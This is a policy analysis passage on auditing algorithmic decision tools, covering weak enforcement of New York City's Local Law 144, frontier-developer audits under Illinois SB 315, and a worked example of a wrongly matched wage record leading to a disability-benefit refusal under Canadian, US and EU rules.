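The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mostly on complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls didn't reach the right department.

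The regulator found 1 problem among 32 companies where another reviewer found 17 potential violations. It is probably missing most violations, although 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because rejected candidates usually can't tell that software scored them, let alone whether the employer should have commissioned an audit.

The penalties are a weak deterrent if violations are rarely caught. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so 250 working days could cost up to $374,000. With a 1% chance of being caught, however, the expected penalty is at most $3,740. An employer might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit over a published ratio much more. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't apply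 to them.

A better mandate would start by requiring employers to disclose how they decide whether a tool needs outside review. They could have to register every tool that scores candidates, including those they consider exempt, and give a one-paragraph reason for each exemption. The regulator could then check a random sample of the exemptions. Canada's published questionnaires provide some of this openness, since outsiders can read how a department arrived at its impact level.

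A newer group of laws requires audits of AI developers, not of the decisions made with their models. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a lender in Chicago uses one of these developers' models to refuse a loan, SB 315 doesn't require anyone to audit the lender or the refusal.

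### One benefit refusal under three regimes

Suppose a woman who can't work and has had no wages for two years applies for a disability benefit. The agency buys wage records from a payroll company, whose database has merged her record with that of someone who has the same name and a full-time job. Software matches the record to her application and recommends refusing it because she seems to earn too much. An officer looks at the same record, agrees, and sends her a letter that truthfully gives the agency's reason as "earnings above the limit".

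**Canada.** Comparing her earnings with a limit fixed by law would be outside the directive, because it takes no judgement. But the scope guide includes software that matches data from several sources for an officer, so the system as a whole is covered. At level 2, an expert would have reviewed it before launch and might have asked how often the matching goes wrong. The woman gets an explanation and information about how to challenge the decision. Level 3 would also require a human to make the final decision, but an officer already made this one using the wrong record.

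**United States.** If a federal agency runs the programme, the system counts as high-impact because its output was the main basis for the refusal. The agency is required to have tested the system and had it reviewed by someone who didn't develop it. The memorandum also tells agencies to offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Her appeal may well succeed if she can prove she didn't earn the money, but proving she has no job could take months.

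In the European Union, new software of this kind will count as high-risk from December 2027, and its developer will assess it without outside review. The agency will have to consider the software's effects on fundamental rights and explain the decision if she asks. She can already use data-protection law to see the wage record and have it corrected. If the matching method is secret, a court or regulator can examine it. These protections all depend on her realising that the wage record is the problem.

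None of the three regimes requires anyone to verify this woman's earnings with a separate source before the refusal takes effect. They do impose general duties to use accurate data. Canada's directive requires departments to validate their data, and EU law requires reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. An agency could satisfy these duties by showing that 99.5% of its matches are right, but if it makes 100,000 matches a year, 500 people will still have someone else's wages recorded as their own.

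Legislatures can require corroboration of individual decisions despite concerns about delay and expense. The US Congress did so in 1988 with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which applies when a federal benefit programme compares its records with other government databases. Before an agency refuses, cuts or stops a payment because of a match, it must generally verify the information independently, notify the person and give them time to respond. For income, the agency must confirm the amount, the period, and whether the person actually had the money for their own use. Checking these details with the employer would also reveal that an agency had matched the wrong person.

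The 1988 law has exceptions. An agency's data board can waive verification for some information about other federal benefits if it is confident that the data is accurate, and an agency can act sooner to protect public health or safety. The agency can also verify the data itself, so the law requires separate evidence but not an outside auditor. The law covers matches between government records, so this woman would have had more protection if the mistake had been in a state's wage database. It wouldn't normally apply to wage data that an agency buys from a payroll company.
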